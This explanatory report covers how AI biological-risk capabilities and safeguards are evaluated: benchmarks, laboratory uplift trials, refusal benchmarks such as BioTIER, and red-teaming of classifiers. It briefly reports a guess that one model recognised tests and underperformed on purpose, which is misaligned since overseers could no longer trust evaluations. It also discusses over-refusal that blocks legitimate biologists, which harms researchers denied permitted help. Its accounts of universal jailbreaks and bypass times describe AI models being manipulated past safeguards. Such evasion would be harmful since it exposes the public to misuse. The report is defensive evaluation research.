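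OpenAI's adjustment counts every refusal as correct, which gives the top of the range, 84% in the example. It would be a poor way to compare two models, because the one that refused more would gain more marks.

Two models with the same knowledge of biology can score differently on a test if one refuses more questions. GPT-Rosalind-6 has exactly the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that on OpenAI's test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, where refusals earn no marks, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%.

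In ABLE's agent tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it could not help, suggested a safer alternative, and then did work that met many of the original task's criteria. When calculating the corrected score, SecureBio excluded every run that contained a refusal statement, even if the agent went on to earn marks. On one task, every run contained such a statement, so SecureBio could not calculate a corrected score. The raw score for that task was above zero, so the correction removed evidence of what the model could do.

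A variant without trained refusals avoids most of these difficulties, but SecureBio did not have one for GPT-5.5.

### What the tests found in GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio had better access to GPT-6.2 Astra, including a railfree variant. It received the first versions of the model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report to OpenAI on 13 November, four days before the public release. It published a summary in December. An early version with the classifiers off had a fault in its refusals, which OpenAI corrected before release.

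GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the VCT after correction for refusals, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra and nearly three times the expert baseline. It also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, an updated version that SecureBio describes as more resistant to shortcuts. A shortcut is a way of choosing the right answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test, such as noticing that the longest option is usually correct. If GPT-6.2 Astra had relied heavily on shortcuts, it would probably have done worse on VCT-v2.

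On the other written tests, it improved modestly on the HPCT but scored lower than before on the MBCT and World Class Bio. The agent results were also mixed. On ReproBAIT, the railfree variant reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the original tools' performance, so on at least one task its version worked better than the published one. On the DNA screening task, it scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree variant.

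OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. According to thezvi's review of the system card, scores fell slightly on the tests for the High threshold and rose slightly overall on those for the Critical threshold. Sequitur Research, however, found large improvements in its simulated laboratory project. These results do not necessarily conflict, because a model can become much better at long tasks without learning many new facts, and written tests would show little of that change. thezvi's best guess is that the model recognised some of the tests and underperformed.

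### When a benchmark stops being informative

A benchmark is saturated when the best models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them or show how much a new model has improved. With biological benchmarks, the comparison with human experts has become uninformative first. By the time SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, earlier OpenAI models had outscored the experts on the MBCT, the HPCT and World Class Bio. GPT-5.6 Sol then beat every expert on all four benchmarks, which put it in the 100th percentile, so a better model's percentile can't be any higher.

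Scores on the VCT rose from 52% for GPT-5.5 to about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The test can still rank these models, but it can't show whether the difference between 52% and 61% matters for safety, since both scores are far above the experts' scores.

OpenAI's older tests have a similar problem. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests, including several on laboratory troubleshooting and general knowledge of biological risk. GPT-Rosalind-6 has an adjusted score of 85.0% on the knowledge test, so a later model can gain at most 15 points. Such a test can support treating a model as High, but it is much less useful for judging how close the model is to Critical.

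Other tests are harder for current models. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 37.7% on a genomic data analysis test, up from 16.7% for its predecessor, and 49.6% on a medicinal chemistry test, up from 28.9%. OpenAI uses these tests to show how useful the model is to scientists. The tests don't measure risk, although a model that analyses data better could also help people with bad intentions.

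Small changes in test conditions can make progress hard to track. OpenAI first reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 61.6% on World Class Bio, then corrected the figure to 59.2%. The model had been able to search the web during the test, unlike the models it was compared with. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on the same benchmark, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies about 59% for GPT-5.5, but its pre-release checkpoint had scored 53.2% in April. The later figure may come from the released version or a different set-up, so a difference of a few points between two models may have little to do with their knowledge of biology.

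Comparing models from different developers is harder still. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked several system cards against the STREAM reporting standard and found that developers sometimes reported the same benchmark differently. OpenAI's report on its o3 model fully or partly met 11 of the 20 relevant criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Unless developers report details such as the number of attempts and how they treated refusals, readers can't tell whether two scores are comparable.

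OpenAI introduced several newer tests with GPT-6.2, which Turner describes from the system card. They move away from knowledge that a model might have memorised and towards research ability:

- Bio-Probe measures how well a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, and the model has to estimate a probability for each hypothesis it receives.
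- EUREKA-Bench measures whether a model can develop new computational methods for biology. OpenAI marks the accuracy of each method's predictions separately from its novelty, so an original idea that doesn't work can't earn a high mark for accuracy.
- Sequitur Research's simulated project, which represents several weeks of laboratory work, tests whether a model can design an experiment, recover from mistakes and interpret the data.

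These tests are closer to what the Critical threshold describes, but they are harder to interpret. Bio-Probe's results are unpublished, so the model should not have seen them in training, but there are only 21 of them. If OpenAI scored the model by its share of correct predictions, one lucky guess would raise the score by almost five percentage points. The Sequitur simulation assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility, so a strong performance would be more relevant to an established laboratory than to a novice with little equipment.

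Real laboratory data are also less tidy than the material in most written tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced BioBasicsBench, 100 routine tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because benchmarks often use charts and images selected for scientific papers. Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and contradictory observations, and a model that does well on the selected examples may do worse on these.

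## Do test scores predict what a person could do in a laboratory?

High benchmark scores have so far poorly predicted how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models. That summer, researchers had novices do real laboratory work with help from o3 and other leading models. The novices completed the main set of tasks no more often than people who had only the internet.

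### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people with the skill level that concerns them, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use a model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. If participants chose their own group, those already good at using AI might choose the model, and the researchers could not tell whether a difference in results came from the model or from the people using it.

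The internet-only group provides the baseline, since a novice can also learn from videos, textbooks and published methods.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they give them a harmless task that needs similar skills. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) say the task must stay safe even when someone makes a mistake, and should resemble work that a plausible attacker would do. It should also be hard enough that few people can finish it without AI, because a model can't add much if nearly everyone succeeds anyway. They recommend splitting the task into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which shows where the model helps.

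Researchers also choose the main measure of success, called the primary endpoint, before they see any results. If they tested 20 measures at the usual 5% level and the model had no effect, they should expect about one to look significant by chance. Fixing the endpoint in advance stops them from choosing that one as the main measure afterwards.

Researchers who test whether a model helps people complete a task often report the result as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means people with the model succeeded twice as often.

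### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The trial ran for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, at Active Site, a research nonprofit. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

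The study randomly assigned 77 participants to the group with models and 76 to the internet-only group. Those in the group with models could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Before being assigned to a group, all participants had four hours of training in how to use language models, but the study gave them no training in laboratory work. They received a set of goals and a list of supplies that included irrelevant items, and had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work out how to meet the goals.

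The primary endpoint was completing the three "core" tasks out of five, which together stand in for the main work of producing a virus. The materials were low-risk and the tasks were unconnected, so no one carried out the whole process. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four participants (5.2%) in the group with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives rounded percentages for the individual tasks. Readers can work out the number of people from these, because one person is about 1.3 percentage points of either group.

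| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Production of a harmless virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The risk ratio for the primary endpoint is 0.79, meaning that people with a model succeeded somewhat less often than people without one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a large reduction in success and with more than a doubling. If one more person with a model had succeeded, the ratio would have been 0.99, or almost no difference. With two more, it would have been 1.18, in favour of the models.

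Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet-only group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the group with models (about 31) to finish the core tasks. The tasks were much harder than expected, and far fewer people finished. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

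A group of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, also greatly overestimated how many participants would succeed. They expected success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The ratio between these figures, 2.25, still lies inside the trial's confidence interval, so the result does not rule out their forecast of how much a model would help.

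#### The estimate of 1.4

Because the primary endpoint gave so little information, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28% would complete it with a model, though the true figure could plausibly be from 15% to 52%.

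This estimate uses more of the data than the primary endpoint, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also covers only one task. For completing all three core tasks, the same method gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about whether they had a modest effect or none.

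Some other measures support a modest effect. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 with models completed the cell culture task, compared with 40 of 64 without. That difference is statistically significant, but the difference among all participants is not. Excluding dropouts can also make the groups less comparable than they were after random assignment.

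### What went wrong for the people with models

Many commentators took the result as evidence that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, since a model can describe a technique but can't give someone the practical skill to perform it. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026, tested this explanation by reviewing the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

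The researchers looked closely at molecular cloning, the one task on which the group with models did worse. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set and a suitable method for combining them. A model should have been useful for this part, because participants could do it entirely on a computer.

According to the original records, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, 56 of them requested the correct ones, and 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested incorrect materials. The notebooks show that only 33 people used the right materials in their final attempt, and four of those used the wrong method. That left 29 people who reached the hands-on step with a choice that could have worked, so the hands-on work was less of an obstacle than the original records suggested.

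Of the 56 people, 12 succeeded at the hands-on step, a rate of 21%. Among the 29 who had the right materials, the rate was 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as the highest the rate could be, because nobody knows how the others would have done with the right materials. They may have been less careful in general, in which case better advice would have helped them less.

If all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people in the group with models would have completed the task, compared with the 14 who did so with the internet alone. This is a rough estimate based on an optimistic assumption, but it shows that bad advice could have hidden a substantial benefit on this task.

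Hands-on skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable choice failed. But the first problem for many participants was a wrong answer to a question that needed no practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect future trials to find more uplift, but they tested only the newer models' advice, not what novices did with it.

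Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue more broadly against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest route takes only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture results give this some support. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. But almost no one completed all three core tasks, so the full sequence was still difficult even though one step was easier than expected.

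### Other trials

#### A pilot at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran their trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT running o1, an older OpenAI model, and the other five could use only the internet. They had to make a common laboratory bacterium produce a harmless protein, a task that took about three days.

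On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without had finished. The researchers then checked the samples for the protein and found it in those of three people with ChatGPT and two without. Staff had helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

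The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could use video and voice, the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. o1 seemed to solve this problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should concentrate on describing how people use a model, since circumstances vary too much for a formal statistical test to be worthwhile. The Active Site trial suggests that both description and formal testing are useful. Its random assignment and fixed endpoint made the comparison credible, and the transcripts showed why so many people failed.

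#### Tasks on a computer

The results are very different when people work only on a computer. In a trial published in February 2026, Scale AI worked with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley to test novices on sets of biology questions and tasks, with or without a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that across eight sets of tasks the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Scale AI says the novices with models also beat trained experts on several benchmarks. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

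*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the trial, reports accuracy of about 5% without models and 17% with them. The ratio of those scores is about 3.4, so the figure of 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical adjustment. Either ratio means the models helped a lot, but on these figures the novices still got most of the questions wrong even with them.

#### Attack plans on paper

Developers have also tested whether models help people write attack plans, which experts then rate. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Participants in the biological part had passed at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. The experts did not know which plans a model had helped with.

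Amazon used three groups:

- One group planned with a model from the start.
- Another planned with only public tools, such as a search engine.
- A third planned with public tools on the first day and revised its plans with a model on the second.

Gupta and colleagues separately assessed how much a model helps people write a new plan and how much it helps them improve an existing one. They confirmed a material improvement only in the radiological scenarios. In other areas, including biology, some of the instructions were as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed no gain for the people using them.

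In the test of revision, the people who planned only with public tools did not return on the second day. Any improvement the revising group made could therefore come partly from the extra day of work, and there is no way to tell how much.

Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier trial, run by RAND, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. The plans did not differ significantly in viability, but the study used models from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues also say that the OpenAI and Anthropic assessments they reviewed relied on experts' judgement, with no control group. In 2024 OpenAI did publish a study with human participants, which Hong and colleagues class among the trials of written planning and information retrieval.

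### Why the results differ

The type of task explains much of the difference between the Scale AI and Active Site results. Someone answering a question on a computer can get full marks by copying a model's answer, but in a laboratory they have to recognise which part of the answer applies, find the right equipment and notice when something has gone wrong. Participants in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique should look like.

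The choice of endpoint also affects the results. Scale AI could give credit for every correct answer, but Active Site's primary endpoint counted a person only if they completed all three core tasks, so completing two counted the same as completing none. This strict endpoint is closer to the real concern, because an attacker who failed at one essential step would fail overall, but it leaves very few successes to compare.

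Active Site's participants got access to GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39, so they did most of their work with older models. Benchmark scores have continued to rise since then. But o3 had already outscored almost all the experts, and access to it did not produce a clear gain in the laboratory. Higher scores are therefore weak evidence of greater uplift unless the newer model also corrects the mistakes that held novices back.

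*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that a model may help people with basic university training in biology more than complete novices, because trained people can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This is plausible, since experts write most benchmark questions and a novice may not know how to ask them. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience changed the model's effect on cell culture, but nearly all of their participants had so little experience that a difference would have been hard to see.

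Participants who had longer exchanges with the models were not significantly more likely to complete the cell culture task, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Four hours of general training may not have been enough to teach people to use the models well. If so, the trial measured what ordinary beginners could do with the models in 2025, and more skilled users might have got further.

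### Laboratory evidence for newer models

The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced a large laboratory study comparing novices with AI to novices with only the internet. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, were to fund it, and an independent advisory board would review the findings before publication. Hong and colleagues name the same two funders, used the same design and had an advisory board that authorised publication, so the announced study is almost certainly the Active Site trial, not a second study with results still to come.

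The funding matters because the Forum's members are developers whose models were in the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board, and staff from several AI companies helped with the design. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. They also registered the trial in advance and published their analysis code, so outsiders can check whether the analysis followed the plan.

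No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. The simulated laboratory project that Turner describes is no substitute, because GPT-6.2 Astra did the work itself, so no novice could misunderstand an instruction or make a mistake at the bench. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial and suggests extending the method to more experienced people, such as PhD students.

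A repeat trial could change how experts see the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of the risk also moved much closer together after they saw the 2025 results and each other's forecasts.

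Developers are unlikely to have such results for every release, though. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that designing a trial, getting it approved and running it takes weeks to months, which they consider too slow for each new model. They propose running a few large trials to find exactly where people get help or go wrong, then building benchmarks from those points. For the cloning task, for example, testers could give a new model the badly worded questions that novices asked in 2025 and check whether its answers now lead to the right materials.

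## How are the safeguards themselves tested?

A model that gives novices better advice is less dangerous if its safeguards keep that advice from people who intend harm. Safeguards can fail by letting a harmful request through (a false negative) or by blocking a legitimate one (a false positive).

A test has to report both how often the model answers harmful questions (false negatives) and how often it refuses harmless ones (false positives). Otherwise, a developer could easily eliminate the first error with a useless model that refuses every question, or the second with an unprotected model that answers everything.

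Reducing the number of attacks a classifier misses often increases its false positives, and vice versa. In 2025 Anthropic tried retraining a classifier on examples of earlier attacks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

### Why a small error rate affects many biologists

Suppose 100,000 honest biologists and 10 people who intend harm use the same model. Its safeguards stop 90% of the harmful users and wrongly block 1% of the honest ones:

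| | Users | Blocked | Not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest biologists | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| People who intend harm | 10 | 9 | 1 |

A block is weak evidence that someone intends harm. Of the 1,009 people the safeguards block, only nine do, or fewer than 1%, because there are so many honest users that even a low error rate blocks far more of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the safeguards would block 100 honest biologists, and people who intend harm would still be only about 8% of those blocked.

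The example counts people, but developers usually report the share of requests or conversations blocked. If each request from an honest biologist had a 1% chance of being blocked, someone who made 50 requests would have about a 39% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). In practice, a virologist would probably be blocked often and an ecologist hardly ever.

An average over all users can hide this problem, because most people don't ask a model about biology. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic said it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A less capable Claude model answered them instead.

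Anthropic said it did this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which reduced these biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 still did not answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists could not yet use it for much of their work. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it gave no figure, so readers could not tell whether the classifier missed more of them than before.

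### BioTIER

SecureBio built a benchmark that measures both errors. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe a set of 542 prompts written by 15 experts with PhDs. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed the reviewers' agreement. The experts sorted the prompts into three tiers:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on the narrow set of topics with the highest risk. Models should refuse these for all general users.
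- Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) has 149 prompts on research that someone could misuse but that scientists also need. Models should refuse these for the public and answer them for verified researchers.
- Related Biology has 144 prompts that models should answer for everyone. Some are ordinary biology, and others are harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as biosafety.

The "refuse" score is the share of the 398 prompts in the top two tiers that a model refuses. The "permit" score is the share of the 144 Related Biology prompts that it answers. The prompts vary in tone, length and directness, so a model can't score well just by refusing every prompt that contains an alarming word.

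Marshall and colleagues gave each model each prompt ten times. If the developer's system blocked the request, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, they used a vote of three smaller language models to decide whether the answer contained what the user had asked for. An answer that gave the information with a warning counted as an answer, while a polite reply with only general information counted as a refusal. This matters because GPT-5.5 had sometimes said it could not help and then done part of the task.

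They tested 52 models between April and July 2026. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly and gives results for newer models in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). The table shows selected results from both.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | High-risk prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April–July | 96.4% | 76.3% |
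| Grok 4.7 | November | About 80% | 97–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 67.2% | About 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | April–July | 5.6% | About 98–100% |

Opus 5.5 has the best refuse score of these models but the worst permit score, so either score alone would be misleading. Answering more benign prompts doesn't always mean refusing fewer harmful ones, though. Opus 5.5 had answered only 37.3% of the benign prompts a week earlier, and its refuse score barely changed when Anthropic's safeguards became less strict.

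Ten of the 24 themes in the Related Biology tier are deliberately close to the boundary, and in the first round of tests the two strictest models' wrong refusals clustered in those themes. Opus 5.5's permit score of 56.7% therefore does not mean that it blocks 43% of ordinary biology questions. The score is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a typical biologist will be blocked.

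An average refuse score can also hide a serious gap. The four models with the highest refuse scores made 42–45% of their mistakes on a single theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. Even those four answered up to 83% of them, so a high average would be little protection against an attacker interested in that subject.

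Attackers can also switch to a more permissive model. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts on the measure Marshall and colleagues used for this comparison. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388. One developer's strict safeguards therefore give limited protection if an equally capable model has weak ones. The most permissive models were mostly older, smaller or open-weight, and so probably less capable, but BioTIER does not measure whether their answers were correct.

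BioTIER also uses single questions and makes no deliberate attempt to get past the safeguards. A high refuse score shows that a model declines when someone asks directly, but a persistent attacker might still succeed. Developers can request access to the benchmark, so they could train a model to recognise its prompts. SecureBio has withheld some prompts to detect this.

### Testing one layer at a time

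A single refusal score does not show which safeguard caused the refusals. Testers can find out by running the same prompts with different safeguards switched on.

| Layers switched on | What the tester learns |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals and classifiers | How the finished product responds to the public |
| Trained refusals only | How often the model itself declines, for example when a customer is exempt from the classifiers |
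| Classifiers only | How much the classifiers catch when the model doesn't refuse |
| Neither | What the model can do, and so what an attacker could gain by defeating both layers |

Suppose trained refusals alone stop 70 of a tester's 100 harmful prompts, classifiers alone stop 80, and the two together stop 90. Adding the classifiers to the trained refusals stops 20 more prompts, while adding the trained refusals to the classifiers stops 10 more.

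In the example, the two layers fail on the same prompts more often than they would by chance. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss about 6 of the 100 prompts (30% × 20%), but both miss 10. A developer that assumed the failures were unrelated would overestimate its protection.

Results can't be compared directly when models are tested with different safeguards switched on. SecureBio ran BioTIER on GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter off and found that the model refused fewer high-risk prompts than GPT-5.4, whose score included its classifiers. GPT-5.5 might have refused less because of its training or because the filter was off. SecureBio drew no conclusion about how the released product would behave.

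Developers can also test the classifiers separately. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic ran its classifiers on several sets of biology questions and the model's answers. The classifiers blocked 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6% of WMDP, a public benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They also blocked everything in a set from Anthropic's own trial of attack planning.

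Anthropic did not aim to block everything in the first two sets, because the sets' designers had left out the most hazardous material. It is therefore unclear how much should be blocked. Blocking 72.3% of a virology test is reassuring if an attacker is asking, but it would also block a virologist with the same laboratory problem.

### What happens when experts attack the safeguards

Developers and governments ask skilled people to attack the system, because tests with a fixed list of prompts can't show how long the safeguards would hold against someone who keeps trying. They measure how many attackers succeed, how much time the attackers need and how good the resulting answers are. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, which works across many questions.

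#### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported the first large study of Anthropic's classifiers. According to Anthropic, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would.

Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four took at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. The 339 excludes everyone who failed at the first question, so the success rate among all participants was lower.

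Anthropic also measured how much information the successful attackers got, by marking their answers against lists of details that the model usually provided without safeguards. Averaged over the eight questions, the attackers' passing answers scored about 4.8 points and the model without safeguards scored about 7.0. Anthropic took this as a sign that many attacks make the model less useful. But the attackers had little reason to improve an answer once it passed, and on one question they scored slightly higher than the model without safeguards.

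The challenge provides limited evidence about biology because its questions concerned chemistry and it tested different classifiers from the ones Anthropic later used in its products. Anthropic warned that the product classifiers might be easier to defeat because they were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the system that followed in January 2026. Anthropic published figures for both generations:

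| Measure | First generation (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | Success rate of attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk weakness found in 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals of harmless queries | Rose by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% in a month of real use |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One | None by January 2026 |

The successor was cheaper to run and blocked fewer harmless queries. Its resistance to attack is harder to compare, because the 4.4% is the share of attacks that succeeded, while the newer figure is a count of distinct weaknesses testers found. An attacker who finds one weakness may be able to use it many times.

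The 198,000 attempts took more than 1,700 hours and produced a discovery rate of 0.005 per thousand. For this rate, the researchers counted only queries from people who had more than 5% of their requests blocked by the classifiers. This excluded people using the test system for ordinary purposes, whose harmless queries would have made the safeguards look stronger.

A rate based on one discovery is very uncertain. Even if every attempt were independent, the true rate could plausibly be about five times as high. The attempts were not independent, because people learn from their failures, and a new idea could be worth more than thousands of earlier tries.

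The 0.05% refusal rate is an average over all kinds of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so, as with the average for Fable 5, the rate for biology could be much higher. If 1% of the harmless queries concerned biology and all the wrong refusals fell on them, the rate for biology would be 5%.

#### UK AISI's tests

Government testers have compared systems from several developers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes attacks on the biological misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to get past the later system's, roughly 40 times as long.

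The increase is large, but it comes from one pair of systems, which AISI does not name. Simple, widely available attacks still worked on other recent systems. AISI also usually found safeguards easier to defeat outside biology, where developers had put in less work. It found hardly any relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097, meaning capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance). The strength of safeguards seems to depend mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

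AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, including the one that took more than 7 hours to break. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Anthropic's finding that attacks often make a model less capable is more reassuring. In tests of its first-generation classifiers, some attacks reduced the model's score on a difficult science benchmark from 74% to as low as 32%, but the loss varied widely. Anthropic warned that attackers could probably find methods that preserved more of the model's ability.

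Seven hours is not long for someone planning an attack over months. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, but it did not measure this. A novice could also use a method that someone else had published, without having to discover one. Protection therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes a weakness, as well as on how long the weakness takes to find.

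### Proposals for a common standard

These tests use different questions, attackers and definitions of success, so nobody can rank the safeguards of two developers by comparing their system cards. STREAM set out how developers should report capability tests, but safeguards had no agreed equivalent. In June 2026 Bhuvana Sudarshan and Luca Righetti, who had also worked on STREAM, proposed the basis for one in GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The report makes seven recommendations to developers:

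1. Report how the safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and a false-positive rate on benign prompts.
2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Assess the safeguards for each major way of offering the model, instead of once per model.
4. Specify how the safeguards will become stronger as the model's uplift increases within a single capability tier.
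5. Explain how new findings lead the developer to reassess and update the safeguards.
6. Set up trusted access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other forms of oversight if these researchers get a model with fewer restrictions.

The first two recommendations address problems seen in existing results. Separate scores for each category would expose gaps like the one in BioTIER, where models with excellent average scores did much worse on one theme. Measuring performance after a bypass would show whether an attacker gets a degraded answer, as in many of Anthropic's tests, or one close to the model's best, as in AISI's.

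The third matters because a developer can release the same model with very different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so a refusal score for Fable would be weak evidence of what a Mythos customer could obtain.

The fourth would make a broad threshold such as OpenAI's High more informative. OpenAI has placed models from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6.2 Astra at that level, although their abilities differ greatly. If a requirement is written only for the level as a whole, a developer could meet it by using the same safeguards for all of them.

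GovAI's proposal is not a binding standard and has not been formally peer-reviewed. Without an agreed standard, governments have had to improvise. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recounts that officials worried people could get around Fable's safeguards and raised their concerns informally once the model was public. A shared test would at least have given both sides the same evidence to discuss.

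#### What the tests leave out

GovAI notes that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards, not the whole system. The missing parts include access controls, which determine who can use which version, and monitoring after release. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards relied on both. The company manually vetted customers who wanted an exemption from the classifiers, and ran slower, more powerful classifiers afterwards to look for attacks that had got through. It also paid outside firms to watch for published jailbreaks and stolen login details.

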